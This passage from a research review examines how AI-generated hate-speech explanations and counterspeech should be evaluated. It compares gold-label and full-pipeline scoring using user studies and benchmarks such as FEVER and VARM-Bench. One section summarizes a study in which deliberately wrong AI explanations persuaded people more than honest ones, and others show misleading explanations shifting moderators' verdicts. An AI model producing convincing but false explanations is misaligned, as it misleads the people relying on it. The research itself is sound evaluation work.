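Readers rated explanations that wrongly called a tweet hateful nearly as highly as those that correctly did so, and higher than correct explanations of why a tweet was harmless. They rated explanations that defended hateful tweets much lower. A false alarm is therefore likely to come with a more convincing explanation than a miss. The choice of tweets probably contributes to this, because HateXplain concentrates on offensive material and some of its harmless tweets contain slurs. A slur is easy to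 cite as evidence of hate, and any explanation of why the tweet is harmless has to account for it. The friendly bicycle post contains no slur, so an explanation calling it hateful might convince fewer people.

The hatefulness scores show how the explanations affected readers' judgement of the tweets themselves. The last column is the difference between the two averages, which measures how well readers told hateful tweets from harmless ones.

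| Explanation shown | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short, "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 | 0.30 |
| Short, "harmless" | 2.73 | 3.57 | 0.84 |
| Short, both | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Step by step, "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| Step by step, "harmless" | 2.69 | 3.81 | 1.12 |
| Step by step, both | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |
| Context only | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.23 |

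Short accusations raised the score of harmless tweets by 0.48. Short defences lowered the score of hateful tweets by 0.39, although readers had rated their persuasiveness at only 2.33, so people can be moved by an argument they find weak. Accusations and defences differed only slightly in their effect, despite the large difference in their persuasiveness ratings.

Combining rows shows how much a gold-conditioned test would leave out. If every tweet came with a short explanation of its correct label, the difference in ratings between hateful and harmless tweets would grow from 0.80 to 1.21 (3.94 − 2.73), and the explanations would look useful. With explanations of the wrong label, the difference would be −0.07 (3.57 − 3.64), so readers would rate the harmless tweets as slightly more hateful than the hateful ones. Short explanations from a classifier that errs equally often on both kinds of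 tweet would help readers more than no explanations only if more than about 68% of its labels were right.

A moderator who reviews only flagged posts is in a worse position, because every explanation they see argues that the post is hateful. The second row shows this case, where the difference between hateful and harmless tweets falls to 0.30. The effect depends heavily on the form of the explanation. Step-by-step arguments that a tweet was hateful widened the difference to 1.14, because they raised the scores of hateful tweets and barely changed those of harmless ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that readers find long, convoluted arguments for a wrong label unsound. But readers rated the step-by-step arguments against harmless tweets 3.47 for soundness, almost the same as the short ones, so the ratings don't support that account for false alarms.

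### How often readers changed the verdict

Wang and colleagues report that the explanations caused readers to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They converted scores of 1 or 2 to "harmless" and scores of 4 or 5 to "hateful", then compared the majority verdict of the three readers with that of readers who had seen no explanation. This comparison doesn't use the gold label, so a verdict that changed to match the gold label would also count as a misclassification.

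One tweet in the study suggests banning Nazis before worrying about what its author tweets. Three readers who saw no explanation scored it 2, 2 and 4 for hatefulness. The three who saw GPT-3's short accusation that the tweet "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology" scored it 4, 1 and 4. The majority verdict changed from harmless to hateful, even though the readers who saw the accusation rated it only 2.0 for persuasiveness.

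Each condition used different people, with three readers per tweet, so some verdicts would have changed by chance. The study had only one group without explanations; a second would have shown how many. The shifts in the average scores are stronger evidence, because each average comes from about 150 ratings and the two large shifts from short wrong explanations are statistically significant.

Some readers who changed their minds may also have been right to do so. *HateXScore* (2026), which proposes measures of explanation quality for hate speech, discusses a post on which a model disagreed with the HateXplain label but gave a well-justified explanation. Moderators might side with the model and consider the gold label debatable. The same could well be true of the 50 tweets on which the original annotators were split.

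### Moderating 30 posts with a model's help

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, avoided most of this ambiguity by choosing their posts carefully. They took 30 from the corpus of Sap and colleagues: ten easy, ten subtly toxic and ten that looked toxic but weren't. The 20 hard posts all came from a trained classifier's mistakes, so correct-only scoring with that classifier would have excluded them. From those mistakes, the team removed posts with wrong gold labels and kept those that at least two of the researchers considered hard but unambiguous.

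The 454 participants were crowdworkers who had passed a short qualification test. For each post, they chose whether to allow it, let users hide it, put a warning on it or block it. The researchers counted the first two choices as "harmless" and the last two as "toxic". One group of participants had no help. A second saw only the name of the group that a post supposedly targeted, a third saw explanations written by GPT-3.5, and a fourth saw explanations written by the researchers.

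Without the gold label, GPT-3.5 first predicted whether the post was offensive and then wrote an explanation for its prediction, the order a pipeline would use. Participants saw the explanation but not the predicted label.

The table shows how many of the model's explanations supported the right verdict and how accurate the participants were. The figures for participants without help come from subtracting the published gains from the accuracy with expert explanations.

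| Posts | Model explanations that were right | Accuracy without help | Accuracy with model explanations | Accuracy with expert explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard toxic | 60% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Hard harmless | 90% | 72.4% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | about 98% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All 30 | 83.3% | 75.7% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

On the hard toxic posts, expert explanations added 7.2 points and the model's explanations added nothing. The paper's abstract reports a 2.4-point gain from the model's explanations on these posts, which doesn't match the detailed results.

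Explanations had large effects in opposite directions, which the average hides. For a post that stereotypes transgender people, GPT-3.5's explanation spelled out the stereotype, and accuracy rose from 39.7% to 60.2%. For another subtly toxic post, GPT-3.5's explanation described the post as harmless, and accuracy was 39.8% among participants who read it, compared with 55.4% among those who had no help.

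These results allow a rough estimate of how much a wrong explanation lowers readers' accuracy. If the model's six correct explanations of hard toxic posts helped as much as the experts' did, by an average of 7.2 points each, the four wrong ones must have lowered accuracy by about 12 points each to cancel the benefit. On such posts, a model would then have to be right about 63% of the time to avoid lowering accuracy overall, which is close to the 68% that follows from the tweet experiment.

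The estimate also gives a value for v_m, the worth of what a pipeline produces after a miss. The *e-ViL* rule sets v_m to zero. If six explanations out of ten each add 7.2 points and the rest count as zero, the expected benefit is 4.3 points, but the participants got no benefit. Giving no credit for explaining a wrong label can therefore still be too generous, because an explanation that misleads its reader is worse than no explanation.

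A benchmark of only the easy posts would have given a very different impression. The model explained all ten correctly, but participants hardly needed its help, since they were right at least 97% of the time with or without it.

### Whether the reasons add anything to the verdict

GPT-3's explanations of tweets usually began with a phrase such as "This tweet is hateful because", so readers may have been following the verdict and ignoring the reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of verdicts and reasons in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. Their 1,192 participants rated how true news headlines or trivia statements were, received feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts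 were wrong.

In the experiment, wrong verdicts with reasons raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones more than wrong verdicts alone did. They also persuaded people more than honest explanations did. The researchers chose coherent explanations from several attempts, so a model's first attempt might persuade fewer people.

Participants did find an explanation less credible when its conclusion didn't follow from its premises. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 308 people who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers, but they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent or came with sources.

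Looking for inconsistencies or consulting a source does little to help readers catch a false alarm about an implied insult. The explanation that the friendly bicycle post treats northerners as people who need supervision is wrong but consistent, and readers have no source to consult about what a neighbour meant. Better-written explanations may also lack the inconsistencies that now help some readers notice errors.

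### Showing both sides

Wang and colleagues recommend showing readers the arguments that a tweet is hateful together with the arguments that it is not. Readers who saw both sides gave average scores close to those of readers without explanations, but the short two-sided texts still changed many individual verdicts. Upward and downward shifts can cancel out in an average even though readers still misjudge individual tweets.

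The step-by-step pairs caused fewer misclassifications, but they averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short pairs. Of the 300 people who received the step-by-step pairs, 69 didn't scroll to the end. Excluding those 69 reduced the misclassifications further. A moderator with a long queue may well stop reading too.

A larger test of the idea involved reporting illegal posts under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked people in Germany to find the illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the law each one broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggested law with a rationale, while another 150 saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Everyone received correct assistance on one illegal post and faulty assistance on another.

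| Assistance | Correct choice when the AI was right | Correct choice when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Compared with a single suggestion, arguments for and against lowered results by up to five points when the AI was right, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised them by 28 points when it was wrong. Taken at face value, these differences mean that a single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. People were more easily misled when the AI wrongly suggested a closely related law than when it suggested an irrelevant one. They also took longer with the arguments for and against. When the assistance was correct, the median time was 236 seconds, compared with 204 for a single suggestion.

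This experiment doesn't show that a wrong suggestion is worse than none, because the comparison covers only the two assisted groups. It also provides little evidence about false alarms, because all the assisted posts were illegal and the researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts.

The fact-checking study *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) also found that its 80 crowdworkers relied too much on wrong explanations, and that showing them explanations for both sides reduced the problem. But two-sided explanations were not significantly better than a search engine.

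### Evidence that partly disagrees

Models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 should make fewer mistakes, but readers aren't necessarily better at noticing the ones that remain. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used the newer DeepSeek R1 and V3 on science and mathematics problems too hard for the participants to solve. Half the AI's answers were wrong. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published results.

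| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | about 54% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | about 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | about 47% |

Palod and colleagues emphasize that one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. In their study, these explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only about 4, so overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. With 25 people per condition and eight problems each, a 4-point change could easily be chance. The study provides stronger evidence for showing both sides than for the idea that one-sided explanations do net harm.

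Readers who know the subject may also be harder to fool. Liartis and colleagues had 18 people from organizations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety rate explanations of their system's decisions, written by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and smaller models based on Llama. The raters scored content lower when the system had misclassified the text, but still found the fluency acceptable. Claude's explanations averaged 4.24 out of 5 for content in English and 3.35 in Greek, where the system raised more false alarms. The most common complaint about the Greek explanations was irrelevant information.

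This seems to contradict the high marks that Wang and colleagues' crowdworkers gave to unfounded accusations. However, the 18 raters had also labelled the texts in the evaluation, so they probably had their own opinion before they read an explanation. They rated only the quality of the explanations and did not record whether their opinion of the text had changed. The crowdworkers who gave low marks to defences of hateful tweets were still influenced by them.

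Another approach is to have the model point out relevant evidence that an existing recommendation missed, instead of justifying a decision. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to do this in *ComplLLM*, and they report that its hints improved people's decisions in a preregistered experiment on content moderation. The hints can still be wrong, but the training rewards the model for adding information to the recommendation, which should make it less likely to invent support for a mistake.

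### Ratings collected only under correct labels

Many studies ask people to rate explanations only of correctly labelled posts. With Wang and colleagues' data, such a study would report scores of 3.60 for persuasiveness and 3.70 for soundness for correct accusations, and a platform would consider both scores favourable. The study would leave out the unfounded accusations, which scored only about 0.2 lower. A persuasive style helps readers when the label is right but does harm when it is wrong, so a developer who chooses the generator that is most persuasive on correctly labelled posts may also be choosing the one whose mistakes do the most damage.

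People's own impressions of whether an explanation helped are also unreliable. In the 30-post experiment, 77.1% of participants who saw model explanations agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who saw expert explanations. Yet the model was wrong about four of the ten subtly toxic posts, while the experts were wrong about none.

When Mei and colleagues had people rate the helpfulness of explanations of memes, the raters could consult a human-written reference explanation. That makes it easier to notice a wrong explanation. A moderator has no such reference, so the ratings don't measure how many moderators the same explanation would mislead. To measure this, researchers have to show people explanations of wrong decisions, without the correct answer, and record what they decide about the post.

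Showing annotators a model's output first can distort the gold labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label themes in conversations about local communities, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but many felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels. When the researchers scored models against these labels, measured performance rose significantly. If a hate-speech dataset were labeled this way, a false alarm that convinced two of three annotators would count as a correct decision in the test.

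## When scoring with the correct label is justified

Giving a generator the correct label is sometimes the right way to test it. A researcher may want to compare two generators without a classifier's mistakes affecting the result, or to test a tool whose user has already decided that a post is hateful. Gold labels are also uncertain, so some classifier predictions that differ from them are hardly mistakes.

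### Holding the classifier fixed

If one team tests its generator behind a good classifier and another team uses a poor one, the scores will differ even if the generators are identical. Giving both generators the gold label removes the classifier's effect on the scores. Engineers call this component testing, which means testing one part of a system while supplying everything else it needs from a trusted source.

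Component testing also shows a developer which part to improve. In the earlier worked example, the pipeline scores 0.56 on harmful posts. A perfect classifier would raise this to 0.66, the gold-conditioned score, while a perfect generator behind the existing classifier would raise it to 0.80. Unless false alarms are the bigger problem, the developer should start with the generator. The developer can only work this out by testing the generator on the missed posts with their correct labels.

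Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had an even better reason to use correct labels. They wanted to know whether explanations make professional moderators faster, and which kind works best. The best published model for the more detailed kind had an F1 of only 52.96%. They argued that they couldn't have measured how useful correct explanations are with a model that was wrong about half the time, so they took the explanations from human annotations in PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 hateful and harmless posts.

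The 25 participants were experienced Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 posts: 800 without explanations, 800 with generic ones and 800 with structured ones. A generic explanation was the text of the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. A structured explanation marked words in the post, for example tagging "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

| | Generic explanations | Structured explanations |
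|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who preferred this kind | 2 | 21 |

The moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and structured explanations saved 7.4% of their time. The three moderators who slowed down all had structured explanations in their first round, when the unfamiliar posts would probably have slowed them anyway.

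Calabrese and colleagues included some errors to keep the task realistic. In each round with explanations, 10% of the posts broke no rule but came with an explanation of why they did. Another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The researchers edited these explanations by hand to make them plausible. In one harmless post, the writer repeats an insult to women and answers it with "Shut up". The correct annotation marks that answer as a rejection of the insult, and the faulty version omits this.

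That left 80% of the explanations correct, a rate that Calabrese and colleagues say no available model could reach. The 1.34 seconds therefore estimate how much time good explanations could save. The study doesn't report separate times for right and wrong explanations, but two assumptions give a rough range for a weaker model. If wrong explanations don't affect the time spent on a post, each right one saved about 1.7 seconds, and a model that was right 53% of the time would save about 0.9 seconds per post. If a wrong explanation adds as much time as a right one saves, that model would save only about 0.13 seconds per post.

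Accuracy didn't change significantly with either kind of explanation, even on the harmless posts that came with a false accusation. This suggests that experienced moderators are harder to mislead than the crowdworkers in Wang and colleagues' tweet experiment. But only 80 of the 800 posts in each round tested this, because the other 80 faulty explanations gave bad reasons for the right verdict. The simulation also included no missed hateful posts, so no moderator saw a hateful post explained as harmless.

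Gold labels were necessary here because the question was about correct explanations. A researcher who only wants to compare generators fairly needs to give them all the same labels, and those could just as well be one real classifier's saved decisions. The choice matters because a gold-conditioned test can put generators in the wrong order. In this invented example, the classifier catches 80% of harmful posts and the pipeline writes nothing about the rest:

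| | Quality on caught posts | Quality on missed posts, given the gold label | Gold-conditioned score | Pipeline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Generator B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Generator B wins with gold labels because it writes well about posts that it would never receive in the pipeline.

Misses can reverse the order of two generators only if the lead is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the missed posts can't add more to a generator's lead than their share of all harmful posts, so a generator leading by more than 0.20 would stay ahead despite this classifier's misses. *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs* (Saha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) compared several older language models using only hateful posts as input. One measure was how confidently a trained classifier recognized the replies as counterspeech. On posts from Gab,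 ChatGPT scored 0.90 and the next best model 0.31. By this measure, ChatGPT would stay ahead with any detector that catches more than about 41% of hateful posts.

That guarantee doesn't extend to false alarms, because some generators do more harm than others when they reply to a harmless post. A gentle question hurts the person who wrote the friendly bicycle post less than an accusation does. In their 2023 review of counterspeech research, Chung and colleagues suggest that a reply's tone could reflect the detector's confidence. A test that supplies gold labels can't reward a generator for this, because it never presents a doubtful case.

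### When a person decides first

The same review recommends that generators only suggest replies, as machine translation and email-writing tools suggest text. If a detector misreads an innocent remark, an automatic system may publicly shame the person who made it. The review applies this warning to end-to-end systems too, in which one model writes the reply without a separate detection step. Saha and colleagues also oppose fully automatic counterspeech and want the people who do this work to stay actively involved.

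If developers follow this advice, a person supplies the label, and a test on hateful posts is much closer to real use. Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, tested such a tool with 112 trained volunteers from organisations that counter hatred of Muslims in the UK, France and Italy. The volunteer picked a tweet or pasted in a message, and the tool offered four replies from a collection that such organisations had written earlier. The volunteers edited 999 suggestions and wrote 335 replies of their own after seeing the suggestions. They averaged between two and five minutes per reply, depending on the country and on whether they edited a suggestion or wrote their own, compared with about eight minutes in separate sessions without suggestions.

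The volunteers changed the suggestions so much that editing was about as much work as rewriting. The tool therefore seems to have helped mainly by supplying arguments.

Newer tools generate the suggested replies. In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) had 23 fact-checkers and staff of non-governmental organisations revise 324 replies written by GPT-4o mini. About 40% of the drafts were adequate without edits. The researchers had written all the messages being answered themselves, so that each contained both hate and misinformation. This suits their question of how much a model can help an expert who has already decided to answer.

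Help with writing replies doesn't always save time. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (Schmidt and Koch, 2026) reports a test in which ten people answered three hateful posts unaided and then answered the same posts with a browser tool. The tool required them to enter their own ideas and offered three suggestions to edit. Average writing time rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes. Other participants gave the assisted replies higher average ratings on all five qualities they assessed, especially empathy, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

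All the posts in that experiment came from a hate speech dataset, and the tool has no detector of its own. If a user mistook the friendly bicycle post for an insult and pasted it in, the prompt would present it to the model as hate speech, along with five examples of hateful posts and replies. The experiment can't show whether the user would be more likely to notice the mistake on reading the suggestions or to find them convincing.

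Such mistakes are bound to happen, because people are fallible too. Without explanations, the Snapchat moderators agreed with the gold labels 73% to 92% of the time. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators, some of them bots, made contradictory decisions. When one human moderator contradicted another, the second had 51 days more experience on average.

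Still, a person who chooses what to answer probably makes far fewer unwarranted choices than a classifier that scans all traffic. Suppose 95% of a volunteer's choices deserve a reply. If the generator averages 0.70 on those and 0 on the rest, its overall average is 0.67. The same calculation gave about 0.10 for the invented classifier at 1% prevalence. A gold-conditioned score is therefore a reasonable approximation for the volunteer's tool but a very poor one for the automatic pipeline.

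The gold label may also answer a different question from the one the person asks. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, reviewed 74 studies of counterspeech and held focus groups with five organisations that deal with online gender-based violence. Before deciding whether and how to reply, participants wanted to know when the post appeared, how many people had seen or shared it, and how many followers its author had. Existing counterspeech datasets don't contain this information. A reply to an old post can draw new attention to it, and some of the organisations have strict rules against engaging with perpetrators. A test that requires a reply to every hateful post therefore includes some that a practitioner would deliberately leave unanswered.

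This defence applies mostly to interventions. An explanation meant to help a moderator decide has to appear before the decision, so the label behind it must come from a classifier. The Snapchat experiment is an example, even though people made all the final decisions. If the explanation comes after the decision, a person supplies the label, for example when a platform has to tell a user why a moderator removed a post.

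### When the gold label is one of several readings

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers annotate almost 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages and showed them the surrounding conversation. They found that apparent disagreements often reflected defensible alternative interpretations. Some of a pipeline's errors may also reflect such interpretations.

*Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) cites one study in which even researchers who knew the definition of hate speech reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.38, and another in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged comments more toxic than a control group did. The majority label can therefore depend on which raters a study recruits.

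We can estimate the effect on the gap by giving each annotator's view equal weight. Suppose two of three annotators consider a missed post harmful. In the worked example, a reply written with the gold label is worth 0.50 if those two are right. If the third is right, the reply is unwarranted and does, say, 0.10 of harm. Its average value is (0.50 + 0.50 − 0.10) / 3 = 0.30, so the pipeline loses 0.30 instead of 0.50 by not replying. If annotators split this way on half of all missed posts, the gap on harmful posts shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08. Even if they split this way on all missed posts, the gap is still 0.06.

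Disagreement can make a bigger difference to false alarms. If only one of three annotators considers a post harmful, its gold label is "harmless" and a reply counts as a loss of 0.10. Averaged over the three annotators' labels, the same reply is worth (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.10) / 3 = 0.10, a small gain. A pipeline whose false alarms are mostly on split posts could therefore be much better than its precision suggests. Whether one annotator's view should be enough to justify a public reply is a question of values, particularly if that annotator belongs to the group under attack. Some false alarms, such as reprimands sent to people who were arguing against hate, are hard to defend under any interpretation of the post.

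In the Reddit logs, disagreement between moderators seems to explain only a minority of a model's errors. Alipour and colleagues asked six language models whether moderators had finally approved or removed each comment in an evenly split sample. The best model's macro-F1 was 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and about 0.51, close to guessing, where human moderators had contradicted each other. If F1 roughly approximates accuracy and one case in seven is disputed, only about a sixth of the model's errors would be on disputed cases.

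The true share could be higher, because a case can count as undisputed if no second moderator looked at it. The models also received each comment without the surrounding conversation, and the logs cover every kind of rule-breaking, so this is only indirect evidence about hate speech.

Accounting for disagreement among annotators can show that some of a classifier's errors are defensible, but it doesn't always raise the classifier's score, because some of its correct answers are also open to dispute. Even a classifier that always matched the majority would disagree with the minority on every split post. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes a method called disagreement deconvolution, which estimates a lower bound on a model's performance after allowing for variation among annotators.

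Uncertainty about labels also doesn't justify giving them to a generator as facts. If annotators disagreed about a post and the generator is told it is "harmful", it can write a confident accusation, which the evaluation will compare with a reference written under the same assumption. The pipeline's decisions on such posts may deserve more lenient scoring, but so does a generator that expresses doubt. Calabrese and colleagues note that moderation still requires a single decision for each post.

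### Asking who supplies the label

Before choosing a test, researchers should establish who will supply the label when the generator is in use. They should then give the generator labels from the same source in the evaluation.

| Source of the label in use | What to give the generator in the test |
|---|---|
| A classifier | The classifier's own decisions, on harmless posts as well as harmful ones |
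| A volunteer who chooses posts to answer | Posts that such volunteers chose, including any they misread |
| A moderator who has already ruled on the post | The moderators' actual rulings, including those that colleagues later reversed |
| Nobody yet, because the study asks what correct explanations could achieve | Gold labels, with the result presented as an upper estimate |

The 2021 study with 112 volunteers comes close to the second row because the volunteers themselves found tweets to answer, although software helped with the selection. The platform found tweets by searching for about 20 keywords and hashtags in each language, and some volunteers complained that it missed hateful messages that didn't contain these terms. An evaluation of the whole service, unlike one of the suggestions alone, would have to count those messages as misses.

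The same generator can be used with labels from experts or from a classifier. In the study by Martone and colleagues, 40% of drafts were adequate without edits, and those drafts are useful to experts who choose which posts to answer. Suppose a platform instead sent such drafts automatically, using the hypothetical classifier with 14% precision at 1% prevalence. Even if 40% of its replies to hateful posts were adequate, only about 6% of all the replies it sent would be both warranted and adequate.

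## Benchmarks that score the whole pipeline

A benchmark that scores the whole pipeline needs harmless posts as well as harmful ones, and a rule for scoring whatever the system writes after a wrong decision. Collecting the posts costs money, and choosing the rule means deciding how bad each kind of error is. Benchmarks for fact-checking and for answering questions about images solved parts of this problem years ago, and some moderation benchmarks from 2026 use similar methods.

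### Harmless posts in the test set

*VARM-Bench* (Yuan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,000 comments from Chinese social media, of which 3,600 (45%) are harmless. Of these harmless comments, 1,440 are deliberately difficult. Some quote abuse or object to it, and others mention a group neutrally or criticize someone's behaviour.

Every comment has a reference explanation, which records six decisions: the target, whether it is one person or a group, whether the comment names or implies it, the author's stance, whether the comment is harmful, and the category of harm. Explanations of harmless comments must also include a target and a stance. For the friendly bicycle post, the target would be people from the north and the stance a neutral mention. An explanation that said only "this contains no hate" would fail, because it wouldn't address what made the post look suspicious.

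A language model drafted these references, and four students then checked and corrected all 8,000 in two passes. Having people only rate the references takes less work, as Kmainasi and colleagues did with the ones that GPT-4o wrote from the gold labels. Raters gave the explanations of Facebook's memes an average of 4.04 out of 5 for plausibility, but a model that starts from a mistaken label will probably write an explanation that supports it.

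Harmless posts that look harmful are also harder to label. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) presents ModerationBench, which divides Bluesky posts into random, near-moderated, moderated and safe ones. Two annotators labelled every post. They disagreed on 120 near-moderated posts and 163 moderated ones, and a third annotator settled each case. The first two agreed on every safe post, which suggests that those posts would be easy for a classifier too.

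A test set with a high share of difficult harmless posts creates a different problem by exaggerating how often a classifier raises false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of difficult harmless posts and 0.5% of ordinary ones. If 40% of the harmless posts in the test are difficult, as in VARM-Bench, its false-alarm rate will be 4.3%. If only 2% of the harmless posts on the platform are difficult, the real rate will be about 0.7%. A benchmark therefore needs difficult posts to show what kinds of mistakes a system makes and a random sample to show how often it makes them, with separate results for each.

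### Multiplying accuracy by explanation quality

The overall score in *e-ViL*, mentioned earlier, is a product:

S_O = S_T × S_E

S_T is the share of questions a model answers correctly, S_E is the average rating of the explanations for correct answers, and S_O is the overall score. Suppose a model answers k of N questions correctly, and the ratings of those k explanations add up to R. Then S_T is k/N, S_E is R/k, and their product is R/N, which is the average explanation rating over all N questions when explanations for wrong answers score zero.

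The equality is exact only if S_T is plain accuracy and people rate all k explanations. For each model and dataset, *e-ViL* shuffled the questions and had people rate the explanations for the first 300 that the model answered correctly, so the sample should be fairly representative. But an average over 300 ratings can have a standard error of up to 2.9 points, and RVT led PJ-X in explanation quality by only 1.7 points.

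Raters also had to answer each question themselves, and the researchers discarded their rating if the answer was wrong. This is a sensible way to check that raters are paying attention to a picture. On a disputed post, though, it would remove everyone who disagreed with the gold label, leaving the raters most likely to accept an explanation that supports the label.

The product also hides what kind of errors a system makes. Twenty misses lower S_T by exactly as much as twenty false alarms do.

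### Requiring the label and the evidence together

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking benchmark of 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia. Systems must label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and find the sentences that justify the label. A system earns a point for a supported or refuted claim only if it gets the label right and finds at least one complete set of the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. For claims that lack enough information, the correct label alone earns the point. The FEVER score is the fraction of claims that earn a point.

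Requiring evidence lowers scores considerably. Thorne and colleagues' first system labelled 50.91% of the test claims correctly but had a FEVER score of 31.87%. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition among 23 teams. The winners labelled 68.21% of claims correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.21%. Another team had the seventh-best label accuracy, 57.32%, but came 22nd with a FEVER score of 22.89%.

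FEVER also provides a real case in which correct inputs ranked two systems in the wrong order. Thorne and colleagues trained two versions of their labelling component. Claims that lack enough information have no evidence sentences to train on, so for these claims one version used random sentences from Wikipedia and the other used sentences from a closely related page. With the gold evidence supplied, the random-sentence version scored higher, at 88.00% to 80.82%. In the full pipeline, which had to find its own evidence, it scored lower, at 23.53% to 32.57%. The pipeline often retrieved sentences that were about the right subject but did not settle the claim, and the random-sentence version mistook them for evidence.

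Yuan and colleagues apply the same all-or-nothing rule to moderation in VARM-Bench. An explanation earns a point only if a program can read all six decisions from it, the target roughly matches the reference, and the other five decisions match exactly. GPT-5.5 reached a macro-F1 of 97.6% in judging whether comments were harmful, but only 55.4% of its explanations earned the point. Of the explanations with the right label, 43.2% had a mistake elsewhere. Like S_O, the score is a product of two shares, here the share of labels that were right (about 97.5%) and the share of those that came with a fully correct explanation (56.8%).

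Strict matching can penalize defensible answers. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their system's errors and found that in 21.85% of them, the system had retrieved valid evidence that the annotators had missed. In VARM-Bench, GPT-5.5 did worst at judging whether the target was explicit or implied, the question people also agreed on least (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.671, compared with 0.943 for whether a comment was harmful). After training on the benchmark's own examples, the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.5% to GPT-5.5's 55.4%, probably in part because it had learned the annotators' conventions. GPT-5.5's score therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of its explanations would mislead a moderator.

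### Reporting results with and without the errors

Sammani and colleagues published both filtered (correct-only) and unfiltered (pipeline) scores, which takes almost no extra work because both can be calculated from the same outputs. The earlier ROUGE-L calculation, repeated for three more measures under the same assumption, shows how much the credit for wrong answers varies between measures.

| Measure | Filtered | Unfiltered | Implied average for wrong answers | Share of the filtered score |
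|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 51.5 | 48.7 | 35 | 68% |
| METEOR | 23.1 | 21.5 | 14 | 59% |
| SPICE | 22.1 | 20.2 | 11 | 49% |
| CIDEr | 110.6 | 97.2 | 31 | 28% |

SPICE compares the objects and relations that two texts mention, and CIDEr gives extra weight to words that are rare in the dataset. Both penalize a wrong answer more than ROUGE-L does, probably because the words that change with the answer are the distinctive ones. An unfiltered score therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

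Both scores have to come from the same model. The main tables of *Uni-NLX* give unfiltered results for a version without pretraining and filtered results for one with it, so readers need the supplement to compare the two scores for the same model. Many studies don't combine classification and explanation. For example, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, evaluates classification and explanation quality separately.

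### Replies to harmless posts

Harmless posts have no reference interventions, but FEVER's treatment of claims without enough information suggests giving a system one point for saying nothing about a harmless post and zero for any reply.

Under this rule, a system that does nothing can outscore systems that attempt the task. A third of the claims in the FEVER competition lacked enough information to verify or refute, so a system that gave that answer every time would have scored 33.33% and beaten nine of the 24 entries, including the organizers' baseline. On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, a moderation system that never replied would score 99%.

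The reason is that the rule sets a very high price on false alarms. With p, r and f for prevalence, recall and false-alarm rate as before, and q for the average quality of replies to caught posts, the average score per post is:

p·r·q + (1 − p)(1 − f) = (1 − p) + [p·r·q − (1 − p)·f]

The part in square brackets is the net value from earlier, with the cost of a false alarm, c, set to 1. The rule therefore counts an unwarranted reply as doing as much harm as a perfect reply does good. A cost-weighted score is the same net value, but with a c that researchers choose openly.

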